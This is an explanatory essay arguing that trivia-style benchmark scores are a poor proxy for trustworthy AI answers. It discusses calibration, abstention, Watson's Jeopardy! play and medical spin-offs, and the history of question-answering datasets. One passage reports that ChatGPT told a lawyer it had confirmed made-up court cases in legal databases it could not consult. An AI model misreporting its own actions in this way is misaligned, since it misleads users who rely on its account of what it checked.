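# Why Trivia-Style Question Answering Is a Poor Proxy for Trustworthy Knowledge

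## What is a trivia test, and what makes an answerer trustworthy?

A trivia-style question is a short factual question with one brief correct answer, which the person asking already knows. An example is a quizmaster asking, "What is the capital of Arkansas?" Researchers have long used sets of such questions to judge artificial intelligence. IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and in 2026 AI companies report scores on benchmarks (standard tests) made up of trivia-style questions. The result is usually a single number, the percentage of questions the system answered correctly.

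People often use that percentage to judge whether they can trust the system's answers. The score then serves as a proxy, an easy measurement that stands in for a hard one. A proxy works as long as the two are correlated. Height, for example, is a decent proxy for age among primary school children but not among adults. A trivia score fails as a proxy for trustworthiness if the system with the higher score is riskier to rely on, or if developers can raise the score without improving trustworthiness.

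The features that make trivia convenient for testing also remove much of what matters for trust. A program can mark replies against an answer key because the testers accept only one short answer to each question. The testers pick questions that have answers, so "I don't know" is never the best possible response. They also know the answers already, so nobody acts on the system's reply and a wrong one does no harm.

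### Asking to test and asking to find out

A child doing homework may type the same Arkansas question into a search box because the child doesn't know the answer, which is a quite different situation. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber argued in *Evaluation Paradigms in Question Answering* (2021) that research on question answering descends from two traditions that researchers tend to treat as one, and they named each after a place in England.

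The Cranfield paradigm goes back to Cyril Cleverdon, a librarian who compared card indexes at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield in the 1960s. It aims to serve people who want to find something out, so a good system is one that answers its users' questions. Google and Microsoft followed this principle when they built the test sets Natural Questions and MS MARCO from questions people had asked online. Trivia belongs to the Manchester paradigm, which covers questions asked to teach, compare or probe the answerer. Manchester was the home of the television quiz *University Challenge*, and Alan Turing worked at its university when he proposed judging a machine by whether an interrogator could tell it from a human.

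In the Cranfield paradigm the user knows less than the system, while in the Manchester paradigm the asker knows more and can catch mistakes. Bamber Gascoigne, who hosted *University Challenge*, knew the answers, so a team's confident wrong answer misled nobody. The child at the search box doesn't know the answer and could be misled. Trust is a problem for people like the child, but a trivia test is judged by someone who already has the answers.

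(Even the examiner only has an answer key, and keys contain mistakes. In one of Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber's own examples, an examiner presses a computer to be more specific until it names George W. Bush as the president who appointed Antonin Scalia to the US Supreme Court. Ronald Reagan appointed Scalia, in 1986.)

The contrast is less clean than the two names suggest, because Cleverdon's big innovation was to take users out of the test. Asking people whether each system had met their needs was slow and expensive, so he built a fixed collection of documents, recorded which ones were relevant to each query, and ran every system on it. Critics objected at the time, and Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber note that the argument continues. According to *Performance Evaluation in Multimedia Retrieval* (2024), the Cranfield experiments also used what researchers now call known-item search, where the tester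 knows in advance that the collection contains an item that satisfies the query, and most later evaluations of this kind did not directly consider how users interact with a system. So a test can take its questions from real users and still mark the answers against a key, without involving anyone who needs those answers.

Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber see neither paradigm as a mistake, but they want researchers to say which one they are working in. They suggest that IBM's commercial trouble with Watson may have come partly from having to move from one to the other. They also point out that people learn to avoid questions they expect a system to answer badly, so a test built only from what users ask today can miss abilities that people would use if the system had them.

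### Two systems and 100 questions

*What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (Boyd-Graber and Börschinger) compares the leaderboards that researchers use to rank question-answering systems with trivia tournaments, since both put questions to contestants to find a winner. Who wins depends on what the organisers count. Suppose two systems face the same 100 questions. System A answers all of them and gets 60 right. System B declines 35 and gets 55 of the other 65 right.

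| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 55 |
| Wrong | 40 | 10 |
| Declined | 0 | 35 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Coverage | 100% | 65% |
| Precision | 60% | 85% |

Accuracy is the share of all the questions that a system answers correctly, with a declined question counting as not correct. Coverage is the share that it chooses to answer. Precision is the share of its answers that are correct, which for B is 55 out of 65, or about 85%. (The term comes from document search, where precision is the share of the returned documents that are relevant. Boyd-Graber, in *The Cranfield Paradigm*, a textbook chapter, presents it as one of the field's two core measures.) A simple identity links the three numbers:

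accuracy = coverage × precision

For B, that is 0.65 × 0.846 = 0.55. Accuracy therefore mixes how often a system answers with how often it is right when it does.

A wins on accuracy and B wins on precision, so which is better depends on how the answers are used. Someone who believes everything A produces ends up with 60 true beliefs and 40 false ones. The same person using B ends up with 55 true beliefs, 10 false ones and 35 questions still to answer some other way. A's five extra right answers therefore come with 30 extra wrong ones. That may be a good trade for a crossword, where a wrong answer soon clashes with the words that cross it, but it is a terrible one for the dose of a medicine. The ranking by accuracy is also fragile, since deducting even a fifth of a point for each wrong answer would put B ahead.

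A system abstains when it declines to answer a question, for example by saying "I don't know". To abstain sensibly, it needs an estimate of its chance of being right on each question and a threshold below which it should not answer. These estimates are only useful if they are well calibrated, meaning that the system's stated confidence matches its results. For example, of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, 80% should be right.

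Calibration alone isn't enough, though, as two imaginary versions of system A show. Both get 60 of 100 answers right, so they score 60% on the trivia test, and both are perfectly calibrated. The first version attaches a confidence of 60% to every answer, so a person can't use its confidence to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. The second attaches 90% to 50 of its answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% to the other 50, of which 15 are right. A person who ignores every answer below a threshold of 50% keeps 50 of the second version's answers, with a precision of 90%, which is better than B.

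### Often right, and safe to rely on

The two versions of A get the same number of answers right, but only one is much use to a person who can't check the answers. That version also gives the person a way to tell, for each answer, whether to rely on it. This is roughly what "trustworthy" adds to "often right", and philosophers were arguing about it long before chatbots existed.

Edward Craig (1990), in *Knowledge and the State of Nature*, started by asking what people need the concept of knowledge for. He imagined a small community whose members depend on one another for information, and proposed that the concept serves to mark out good informants. Kusch and McKenna (2018), in *The genealogical method in epistemology*, say that such an informant is typically likely enough to be right for the inquirer's current needs, honest, able to convince the inquirer, within reach, understandable, and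 detectable as a good informant. A trivia score leaves out the last of these. An inquirer can't look directly for people with true beliefs, since that would require already knowing the answer, so they have to look for an "indicator property", a visible feature that reliably goes with being right. If the question is whether a tiger is approaching the village, being at the top of a tree might be such a feature. How reliable the feature must be depends on the stakes. *Epistemic Authority in Context* (Cassidy-Brinn, 2011) explains that an inquirer in a great hurry may settle for slightly better than even odds, while one facing disaster if wrong will demand far more. Craig's critics doubt that detectability is part of what "knowledge" means. MacBain (2004), in *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants*, reports Jonathan Dancy's comparison with medicine, in which a sick person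 wants a healer they can recognise as one, but being recognisable is not part of being a doctor. That may well be right about the concept, but the sick person still needs a way to recognise a healer.

In an example from Colin Radford (1966), someone gives correct answers without being a usable informant. In Ambardekar's retelling in *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief*, Tom quizzes Jean, a French Canadian who sincerely says that he knows nothing about English history. Jean gets many of the answers right, including 1603 for the death of Queen Elizabeth, but feels that he is guessing. Radford concluded that Jean knew the date without believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives two possible objections: Jean may have believed it tacitly, or so hesitant an answer may not count as knowledge. Ordinary speakers seem closer to Radford. For *Knowing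 That P Without Believing That P*, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010) asked passers-by on a university campus about Kate, an "unconfident examinee" who has studied the date, panics in the last minute of an exam, decides to guess, and writes 1603. Of 30 people asked whether Kate knew the date, 87% said yes; of another 30 asked whether she believed it, 37% did. This dispute hardly matters for trust, because Tom can mark Jean's answers correct only by already having them, while someone who needed the date would hear Jean say that he was guessing and would sensibly ask someone else.

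Jean is accurate and underconfident. A system that sounds certain of everything is overconfident, which is more dangerous because the listener has no cue to check another source.

A published accuracy figure cannot supply the missing indicator, because a system that is right 90% of the time does not warrant that degree of belief in each answer. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) gives reasons for this, even when the trust at issue is as modest as believing a shop's website when it lists an item as out of stock. A chatbot's rate of true answers varies with the topic and the wording of the question, differs between chatbots, and can change whenever engineers adjust the system. An average over other people's questions is therefore little evidence about the particular answer a reader receives. Magnus also argues that the cues readers use with other online sources, such as the author's standing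 or whether the text sounds like the work of someone who knows the field, do not carry over easily to chatbots. Magnus makes the much stronger claim that a chatbot cannot be an authority at all, because it has a model of discourse and none of the world. That claim relies on a picture of chatbots from 2023 and 2024, but the point about averages does not depend on it.

### From memory or with a search

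How much evidence a user has for judging an answer depends partly on where the answer came from. In open-domain question answering, a system answers questions on any subject without being given the passage that contains the answer. A closed-book system answers only from what its model learned in training, while a system with search first looks for relevant pages and then answers from them. The standard system that Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber described in 2021 used search. One component retrieved passages, and another picked the answer out of them or wrote one.

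Closed-book accuracy depends on what a model retained from training and can recall when asked. Accuracy with search also depends on finding the right page and reading it correctly, so a model that recalls little can still score well. Comparing a closed-book score with a search score is therefore a poor way to judge which model has learned more.

Search can give the user an indicator of the kind Craig had in mind, because a person can check an answer that comes with a link. The page may still be wrong, or may not support the answer. A closed-book answer offers no such check, and the model's own assurances are a bad substitute. Magnus recounts the case of two lawyers whom a US judge fined in 2023 for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it had no way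 to consult. Chatbots now commonly come with search, so they can consult outside sources, but the system or its user must still decide when to search. Abstention helps with that decision in a way that an accuracy score doesn't show. System B's user can look up the 35 questions it declined, while System A answered everything and so gives its user no such list for finding its 40 errors.

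## What did Watson's win on Jeopardy! measure?

Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful *Jeopardy!* players ever, in a two-game match that aired in February 2011. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) gives the final totals as $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter.

Watson's winning total depended on finding answers, judging which were good enough to give, pressing the button before the other players, and betting sensibly. Only the first two have much to do with whether anyone should rely on Watson, and the match result doesn't separate them from the rest. IBM's researchers tested those two apart from the others on thousands of old clues, and the results are much better evidence about Watson than the broadcast.

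### Penalties for wrong answers

Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) explain in *Building Watson* that the show appealed to IBM partly because it penalizes wrong answers. A *Jeopardy!* board has 30 clues in six categories, and each clue has a dollar value. After the host reads a clue, the first of the three players to buzz in gets to answer. A right answer adds the clue's value to that player's score, while a wrong one subtracts it and lets the other two try. A player who doesn't buzz in loses nothing.

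Suppose a player has a probability c of being right about a clue worth D dollars. On average, answering changes the score by

c × D − (1 − c) × D = (2c − 1) × D

which is positive only if c is above 50%. Watson's default threshold was the same. According to Lenchner, in *Knowing what it knows*, a post on IBM's research blog, Watson tried to buzz if it estimated at least a 50% chance of being right.

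The best threshold for winning the game is actually a bit lower, because silence gives the opponents a free shot at the money. Tesauro and colleagues work this out as follows. Let G be the amount by which a right answer raises a player's chance of winning the game, and let N be the change in that chance (a negative number) if the player leaves the clue to the opponents. A wrong answer loses about G and then leaves the clue to the opponents as well, so it changes the chance by N − G. Answering is at least as good as silence when

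c × G + (1 − c) × (N − G) ≥ N, which rearranges to c ≥ G / (2G − N)

In their simulations of a $1,000 clue early in a game between typical human contestants, G was about 3.25 percentage points and N was about −0.96, which gives a threshold of roughly 44%. IBM kept Watson's threshold at 50%, which may have been prudent because Watson was slightly overconfident around that level and many of its wrong answers there revealed the right one to the other players.

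The best threshold can move much further late in a game. In one practice game, Watson reached the last clue before the final round with $28,000, against $13,500 and $12,800 for the two humans. The clue was worth $800, and the best threshold was zero. Players can stake everything they have in the final round, so a rival with less than half the leader's score cannot catch up. A wrong guess would have cut Watson's score to $27,200, still more than twice $13,500. To keep a chance of winning, the second-placed player would have had to get the clue right whether Watson guessed wrongly or stayed silent, so Watson lost nothing by guessing. In other positions, the best policy was to stay silent however confident Watson was.

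The 50% threshold came from the money a contestant could win or lose on each answer, and other uses of a system's answers need different thresholds. Popular Science's *IBM's Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions to Making Medical Diagnoses* (2011) gave the example of medical diagnosis. An 80% chance of being right was plenty for Watson to risk money on the show, but in a diagnosis it leaves a one in five chance that the patient has something else. IBM therefore designed the medical version to list the possible answers with a likelihood for each.

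### How DeepQA produced an answer and a confidence

Watson's software was called DeepQA. According to Ferrucci and colleagues, the team first built a library of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles, literary works and other sources, then expanded it with related text from the web. Watson had no internet connection during play, but it wasn't closed-book, since it looked up every clue in this stored library.

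Watson first analysed the clue, looking in particular for a word that gave the type of answer. In a clue about chess that asks for "this maneuver", for example, the answer (castling) should be a manoeuvre. The team found 2,500 types in a sample of 20,000 clues, and the 200 most common covered less than half of the sample. The team therefore could not prepare a database for each type, and Watson could simply look up the answer in a database for fewer than 2% of clues.

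Next, several search engines searched the library, and other programs extracted possible answers from the results. Watson typically ended up with several hundred candidates. The right answer was among the top 250 for about 85% of clues. On the rest, Watson had almost no chance, however good the later steps were.

A quick filter then cut the list to about 100 candidates, and Watson searched again for evidence about each one. More than 50 scoring programs rated this evidence. Suppose the clue is "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974" and the search finds the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". A program that counts matching words gives Ford and Nixon nearly the same score. One that analyses the grammar gives Nixon a better score, because the clue asks for the person who received the pardon. Other programs checked dates and places. For a clue about a tax collector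 in Andalusia in 1594, one of them could reject Thoreau because he was born in 1817.

Finally, Watson merged candidates that meant the same thing (such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe") and turned the scores into a probability for each answer. IBM got the formula for this by running the system on old clues with known answers and using machine learning to find which patterns of scores had gone with right answers. If the best candidate's probability was above the threshold, Watson buzzed. The whole process took two hours per clue on a single processor, so IBM spread it over about 2,500 cores to cut the time to between three and five seconds.

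Watson's confidence therefore reflected how often answers with similar evidence had been right on earlier clues. This is a sensible way to get calibrated estimates, but it depends on new questions resembling the old ones. Even *Jeopardy!* changed over time. David Ferrucci, who led the project, recalled in NASA's *ASK Magazine* that Watson did worse on clues written after 2002, when the show's writers had made them quirkier. His team noticed this only because one scientist thought to put the test questions in date order.

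### Two systems that are both 40% accurate

IBM set its goal in terms of precision and the share of clues answered, rather than accuracy. Ferrucci and colleagues estimated that to compete with champions, Watson had to answer about 70% of clues with a precision above 80%, taking no more than about three seconds on each. By the identity from the previous section, that means getting at least 56% of all clues right (0.7 × 0.8) and fewer than 14% wrong.

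A system that answers only when it is very confident answers few questions but gets most of them right. Lowering its confidence threshold raises coverage and normally reduces precision. The team plotted precision against coverage for every possible threshold, which gives a curve instead of a single score.

To explain the curve, they compared two imaginary systems that would each get 40% of questions right if they answered everything. One has perfect confidence estimates, meaning that it gives every right answer a higher confidence than any wrong one. The other's confidence has no connection with whether it is right. With 100 questions, the results are:

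| Questions answered | Perfect confidence estimates | No useful confidence estimates |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 40 right, 60 wrong (40% precision) | 40 right, 60 wrong (40% precision) |
| The 50 with the highest confidence | 40 right, 10 wrong (80%) | 20 right, 30 wrong (40%) |
| The 40 with the highest confidence | 40 right, 0 wrong (100%) | 16 right, 24 wrong (40%) |

The two systems rank equally on accuracy. If every clue were worth one dollar, each would lose $20 by answering everything. If they answered only half the clues, the first would make $30 and the second would lose $10.

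*Jeopardy!* thus rewarded players for judging their confidence well and staying silent when they were likely to be wrong. Many later AI benchmarks count only right answers, so a wrong answer scores the same as a blank.

Real systems showed the same contrast. IBM compared a simple text-search system with one that looked up answers in databases. The text-search system got more clues right when it had to answer all of them, but its precision was nearly the same on the clues where it was most confident, so its confidence was little help in choosing which ones to answer. The database system's confidence was better informed on clues it could interpret, but it had good answers for only a small share of clues. PIQUANT, IBM's question-answering system before Watson, had a precision of 47% on the 5% of clues where it was most confident and 13% over all of them.

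To set a human standard, the team analysed nearly 2,000 past games. Winners typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues and got 85% to 95% of those right, a measure called precision. During his 74 consecutive wins in 2004, Jennings answered 62% of clues on average, with 92% precision. When Watson answered 70% of clues, its precision was about 70% by the end of 2008 and about 85% by the time of the 2010 paper. It had passed its precision target but not quite met its speed target, answering more than 85% of questions within five seconds.

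These figures make Watson look closer to the champions than it was. The human numbers include only clues on which the winner beat two opponents to the buzzer, whereas Watson could answer any clue without competing for the buzzer. Tesauro and colleagues later estimated that the ten best players in their data tried to buzz on 85.5% of clues, whether or not they got in first, with a precision of 91.5%. That is about 78 right answers per 100 clues, compared with about 60 for Watson in 2010. The comparison is rough, because Watson improved again before the match and could have got a few more right with a lower threshold for answering. Still, Jennings and Rutter may well have been able to answer more clues correctly than Watson.

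### The buzzer

Part of the explanation is speed. On his website, Jennings warns casual viewers against assuming that the player who does most of the answering knew the most. All contestants have passed the same hard test, most of them can answer most of the clues, and the winner is often the one with the best timing on the buzzer. (This isn't true of every quiz. In quizbowl, a tournament game for schools and universities, players can interrupt the question as soon as they know the answer.)

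On *Jeopardy!*, players have to wait to buzz until the host has finished reading the clue and a staff member has switched on a light. Anyone who presses too early can't buzz again for a fraction of a second. *How Watson "sees," "hears," and "speaks" to play Jeopardy!* (Gondek, 2010) explains that Watson, which couldn't see or hear, received each clue as text when it appeared on the board and an electronic signal when the light came on. If Watson decided to answer, a mechanical thumb pressed the same kind of button that the humans used.

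People disagreed about whether the buzzer contest was fair. The New Yorker (2011) quoted a surgeon, Scott Wolfe, who said that a computer will practically always win because a person needs about 300 milliseconds to recognise a signal and another 100 to press a button. That holds for someone who waits for the signal, but Gondek pointed out that the best players listen to the host and try to press just as the last word ends. Watson couldn't hear the host and had to react to the signal, so a well-timed human press could beat it. The blog Messy Matters concluded that each side had an unfair advantage, Watson in reaction time and the humans in anticipation. A former contestant argued in Discover's *Jeopardy Champion* that the contest was unfair.

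In practice, Watson had the larger advantage. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that when both opponents were also trying to buzz, Watson got in first about 80% of the time against average contestants and 70% of the time against the very best. Three equally fast players would each get in first 33% of the time. To see roughly how much this matters, suppose that a player tries to answer 70% of the clues and both opponents buzz every time. With the same knowledge, the player would get the first attempt at about half of all clues by winning 70% of those races, but at less than a quarter by winning a third of them.

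In PBS's *Smartest Machine* (2011), a set of answers to viewers' questions, Ferrucci agreed that Watson could dominate the buzzer once it was fast enough, and added that Jennings and Rutter had beaten their own opponents in the same way. He also said that speed helps only players who can tell whether they have a correct answer, since a wrong one loses money. This is a good defence of Watson's win at *Jeopardy!*, but someone asking a computer a question at home isn't racing anybody, so the part of Watson's score that came from the buzzer has no bearing on whether to believe the answer.

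### Bets, and the "Toronto" answer

Each game has four clues on which players cannot abstain. Three are Daily Doubles, which are hidden on the board. The player who finds one must bet at least $5 on it and then answer without competition from the others. The fourth is Final Jeopardy, the last clue, for which players write down their bets after seeing only the category.

The most famous answer of the match came from Final Jeopardy in the first game. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue described a city whose largest airport is named for a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named for a battle in that war. Watson displayed "Toronto", followed by a row of question marks. The right answer was Chicago. In an explanation published by PBS, Ferrucci said Watson had given Toronto a probability of 14% and Chicago 11%, so on an ordinary clue it wouldn't have answered. Watson had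 also learned in training to treat categories as weak evidence, because the correct answers in past "U.S. Cities" categories had included shuffleboard and the Erie Canal. When IBM changed the wording to "This U.S. city", Watson put Chicago first.

An accuracy score would record a wrong answer here and leave out Watson's 14% confidence, which a person relying on Watson would most need to know. One answer can't show whether that 14% was well calibrated. Players bet before they see the clue, so Watson's small bet, $947 of its $36,681, doesn't show doubt about Toronto. Ferrucci attributed the bet to Watson's large lead, the second game still to come, and evidence from past games that category titles are a poor guide to difficulty.

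The last bet of the match had even less to do with confidence in an answer, because Watson staked the largest amount that couldn't lose it the match. *IBM's Watson 'Our New Computer Overlord' in 'Jeopardy'* (Rashid, 2011) reports that Watson bet $17,973 on a clue about 19th-century novelists. Before the bet, Watson had $59,174 over the two games, and Jennings could reach at most $41,200, by doubling his score for the second game. A wrong answer would have left Watson with $41,201. Watson answered correctly, and that one clue supplied about 43% of its winnings in the second game.

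Good betting also made a big difference over many games. Tesauro explains in *Watson's wagering strategies* that Watson set its bets by combining its record in the category so far with a model of its chances of winning from any score, which IBM had trained on millions of simulated games. For the later paper, Tesauro and colleagues simulated Watson first with simple rules for bets, choice of clues and late buzzing, and then with its full strategies. Its share of wins rose from 50% to 70%, with no improvement in its ability to answer questions.

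### What the match left out

IBM and the show's producers agreed to exclude audiovisual clues because Watson couldn't process pictures, sound or video. They also excluded clues that need a spoken explanation from the host, such as those in a category where players split a word into two postal abbreviations ("Vain" gives Virginia and Indiana). The remaining clues still included plenty of puns and riddles, but players could interpret each one from its text without further instructions.

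The match also had only two games, with at most 122 clues between them, and a few large bets can decide the result. Ferrucci and colleagues wrote beforehand that so few games would not give statistically meaningful results about how well Watson answers questions. The practice games are more informative. Watson won 47 of 73 against people who had mostly appeared on the show once or twice, and then, after improvements, 39 of 55 against players who had reached at least the semi-finals of its annual Tournament of Champions. A system that loses about three in ten games to strong players could easily have lost the televised match. Rashid reports that in the second game, Jennings led after the first round, and Watson's confidence was around 20% or lower on several clues, especially in a category about computer keys.

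### From the quiz to the hospital

The victory impressed people who had no interest in quiz shows. Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson* covered IBM's plans for medical diagnosis the week the shows aired. IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* describes Mehta, a Cleveland Clinic physician who had rooted for Watson and wondered how such abilities could be used in medicine.

Some evidence already existed on how well DeepQA handled new questions, but it was mixed. IBM had tested it on questions from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations for search and question-answering systems. These were also short factual questions, but with simpler wording than *Jeopardy!* clues. In 2010 DeepQA got 51% of them right without any adaptation, according to Ferrucci and colleagues. After the team added some components and retrained the system on TREC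 questions, it got 67%, nearly the same as on *Jeopardy!*. So DeepQA could adapt to a new set of questions, but a good score on one trivia set didn't carry over to another without extra work.

IBM first tested Watson on medicine with another quiz. Ferrucci's slides *Building Watson* (2010) mention a trial of the *Jeopardy!* system on 188 diagnosis questions from Doctor's Dilemma, an American College of Physicians competition. A typical question asks which rash is associated with Lyme disease. Real patients, by contrast, arrive with a history, test results and several symptoms, some of them irrelevant.

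Lally, Bagchi and colleagues (2017), in *WatsonPaths*, tested Watson on 500 multiple-choice questions from medical exam preparation. Each question described a patient and asked, for example, for the most likely diagnosis. Random guessing would get 19.8% right, and a simple search method got 30.6%. Watson got 42.0%, even though IBM had adapted it to medicine. The researchers explain that the answer to a *Jeopardy!* clue is usually stated in a single document, while a patient's case often requires facts from several documents and some inference to connect them. Irrelevant details also tended to dilute the scores Watson gave possible answers. A new system, also called WatsonPaths, got 48.0% by splitting each case into smaller factual questions for Watson and then combining the answers.

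Watson's confidence estimates held up better than its accuracy. The same study reports a "confidence-weighted score", which averages the precision of the most confident answer, the two most confident, the three most confident and so on through all the answers. A system with 42% accuracy would score about 42% with useless confidence estimates and about 78% with perfect ones. Watson scored 59.8%, roughly halfway between. After retraining on medical questions, it had kept a fair part of the ability that *Jeopardy!* rewarded, but it was wrong on most of the cases.

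IBM's commercial projects in medicine are better known but harder to connect with the quiz. In 2012, the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston started working with IBM on software to advise on cancer treatment. Auditors of the University of Texas System reported in 2016 that the hospital had spent about $62 million on the project, which never got beyond pilot tests. The audit dealt mainly with contracts and payments, and the auditors explicitly gave no opinion on how well the software worked. Their report is good evidence that the project failed, but we can't infer much from it about the quality of Watson's answers.

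Watson for Oncology was a separate product that IBM developed with doctors from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. It sorted possible treatments for a patient into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies from China, India and South Korea, with 2,463 patients, that compared these ratings with the treatments hospital teams chose. In the eight studies that allowed this comparison, Watson rated the team's choice "recommended" or "for consideration" in 81.5% of cases. Across all nine studies, it rated the team's choice "recommended" in 52.7% of cases.

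The results also varied a lot between hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports 91% agreement for 250 patients at a hospital in Shanghai, while *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* reports 66.9% for 175 patients with the same disease. The difference could come from the patients, local treatment habits or how the researchers counted agreement. Agreement with doctors also doesn't prove that Watson was right, because there was no answer key as there is in a quiz, and a hospital team can be mistaken. These figures don't show which patients did better.

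In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations by Watson for Oncology. The documents attributed these to training on a small number of invented patients instead of the records of real ones. By contrast, IBM had fitted the quiz player's confidence estimates to thousands of real clues with known answers.

Watson for Oncology was a different system with different training data, so its troubles don't show that IBM's measurements on *Jeopardy!* clues were wrong, or that a system good at quizzes must give bad medical advice. The system that scored 42% on exam cases is more relevant, since it was a direct descendant of the *Jeopardy!* system. The oncology product's troubles do count against using the *Jeopardy!* win as a reason to trust whatever IBM sold under the Watson name. A hospital that wanted to know whether the product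 was safe needed tests of that product on patients like its own.

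## How did trivia sets become a standard test of AI?

The TREC questions that IBM tried on DeepQA go back to 1999, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) added a question-answering competition to TREC, which it runs. According to NIST's *Question Answering 1999*, this was the first large-scale evaluation of systems that answer questions on any subject. Over the next 25 years, researchers made such tests much bigger and harder, and much cheaper to mark, but they repeatedly dropped the parts that checked whether a system could tell when it had no good answer.

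### TREC, 1999 to 2002

The 1999 test had 200 questions. According to NIST's *TREC-8 QA Data*, participants and NIST assessors supplied most of them, and a few came from the logs of a system called FAQFinder. Each competing system searched a fixed collection of documents and returned up to five snippets per question, ranked from best to worst. It earned one point if its first correct snippet ranked first, half a point if it ranked second, a third if it ranked third, and so on. The best systems found a correct response to more than two thirds of the questions.

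Human assessors had to read every snippet. Voorhees and Tice (2000), who coordinated the competition, found that assessors had legitimate differences of opinion about what was correct, even for short factual questions, and warned that users would too. In a separate paper, *The TREC-8 Question Answering Track Evaluation*, they found no serious flaws in the method but thought the task should be closer to what a real user does.

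Two of the 200 questions turned out to have no answer in the collection, so NIST left them out of the scores. Later competitions included such questions on purpose and gave systems credit for reporting that there was no answer. In 2002 NIST also introduced a "confidence-weighted score", which, as Voorhees explains in *Overview of the TREC 2002 Question Answering Track*, tested whether a system could recognise when it had found a correct answer. Each system gave one answer per question and listed its answers from most to least confident. WatsonPaths later used this score for medical questions.

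Suppose a system answers four questions and gets two right, so its accuracy is 50% regardless of the order in which it lists its answers. If it lists the right answers first, its precision after one, two, three and four answers is 100%, 100%, 67% and 50%, an average of 79%. If it lists them last, the figures are 0%, 0%, 33% and 50%, an average of 21%.

### TriviaQA and SQuAD 2.0

A few hundred questions were enough to rank systems but far too few to train neural networks, which learn from large numbers of examples. For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected 95,956 questions with answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, where enthusiasts had already written both. A typical question is "Which politician won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2009?"

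TriviaQA was originally a reading test, in which a system received documents along with each question. The team gathered these from Wikipedia and web searches and discarded any that didn't contain the answer. They mention in a footnote that keeping the others would have required systems to learn when to abstain, but they left this for future work. They did, however, ask their human annotator to abstain when the documents lacked the necessary facts. The annotator got about 80% right on the Wikipedia documents, compared with 40% for the best system. The 80% therefore mostly measures how often the documents were good enough, and a system that already knew some of the answers could beat it. The team also released a larger, unfiltered set of 110,495 questions for research on answering without supplied documents.

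A year later, another reading test also required systems to abstain when they had no answer. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) had paired each question with a Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, argued that a system could do well on it by picking the phrase that looked most related to the question, without checking that the phrase answered it. For a new version, SQuAD 2.0, they paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 questions that the paragraphs could not answer. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whales, without naming it, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of the treaty, and a system that only looks for a related phrase picks the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

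About half of the test questions were unanswerable. A system got full marks on these for abstaining and nothing for any answer. On a scale that gives partial credit for overlapping words, the best system scored 85.8 on the old version and 66.3 on the new one. People scored 89.5 on the new version, and a program that always abstained would have scored 48.9.

SQuAD 2.0 tested only a narrow kind of abstention, because the system was given the paragraph and never had to assess its own memory. The unanswerable questions may also have been easier to spot than they looked. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues argued in *Natural Questions* (2019) that little reasoning was needed to identify questions deliberately written to be unanswerable. They also noted that systems already outperformed humans on both versions of SQuAD.

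### Natural Questions and its shorter version

Kwiatkowski and colleagues at Google took their questions from its search engine. They selected queries of at least eight words that several people had typed within a short period, and kept those for which a Wikipedia page was among the top five results. An annotator first decided whether the query was a good question. Bad questions were ambiguous or incomprehensible, asked for an opinion, or had a clear false premise (something untrue that a question takes for granted). For good questions, the annotator looked on the Wikipedia page for a long answer, usually a paragraph, and then for a short answer within it.

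Natural Questions contains 307,373 training questions, 7,830 for development and 7,842 for a hidden test. Annotators found a long answer for 49% of the questions and a short or yes/no answer for 36%. Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept the 51% with no answer because they considered deciding whether to answer "a core part" of the task.

Most closed-book scores on Natural Questions come from a version without those questions. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) created it in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* to test a system that searched all of Wikipedia. They discarded the page that came with each question and kept only questions with a short answer of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words). This left 87,925 training questions (29%) and 3,610 questions (46%) from the original development set, which they used as their test set. A program could then mark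 each answer by checking whether it matched a reference answer, ignoring details such as capital letters, so a system could never earn a point by abstaining.

Discarding the unanswerable questions was reasonable for testing systems that could look beyond a single page. "No answer" in the original data meant only that an annotator hadn't found one on a particular Wikipedia page. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) analysed 800 unanswerable questions from Natural Questions and a similar multilingual set, and found that some had answers elsewhere on the web. Some of the discarded items weren't questions at all. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) found 20 of these in a sample of 100 unanswerable items, including a search for a Mariah Carey tour.

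The filter also removed many questions that matter to users, such as those that rest on false premises or need a paragraph of explanation. A name or a date is not a good response to these questions. The shorter version of Natural Questions still has real users' wording, but it has the same form as a trivia quiz.

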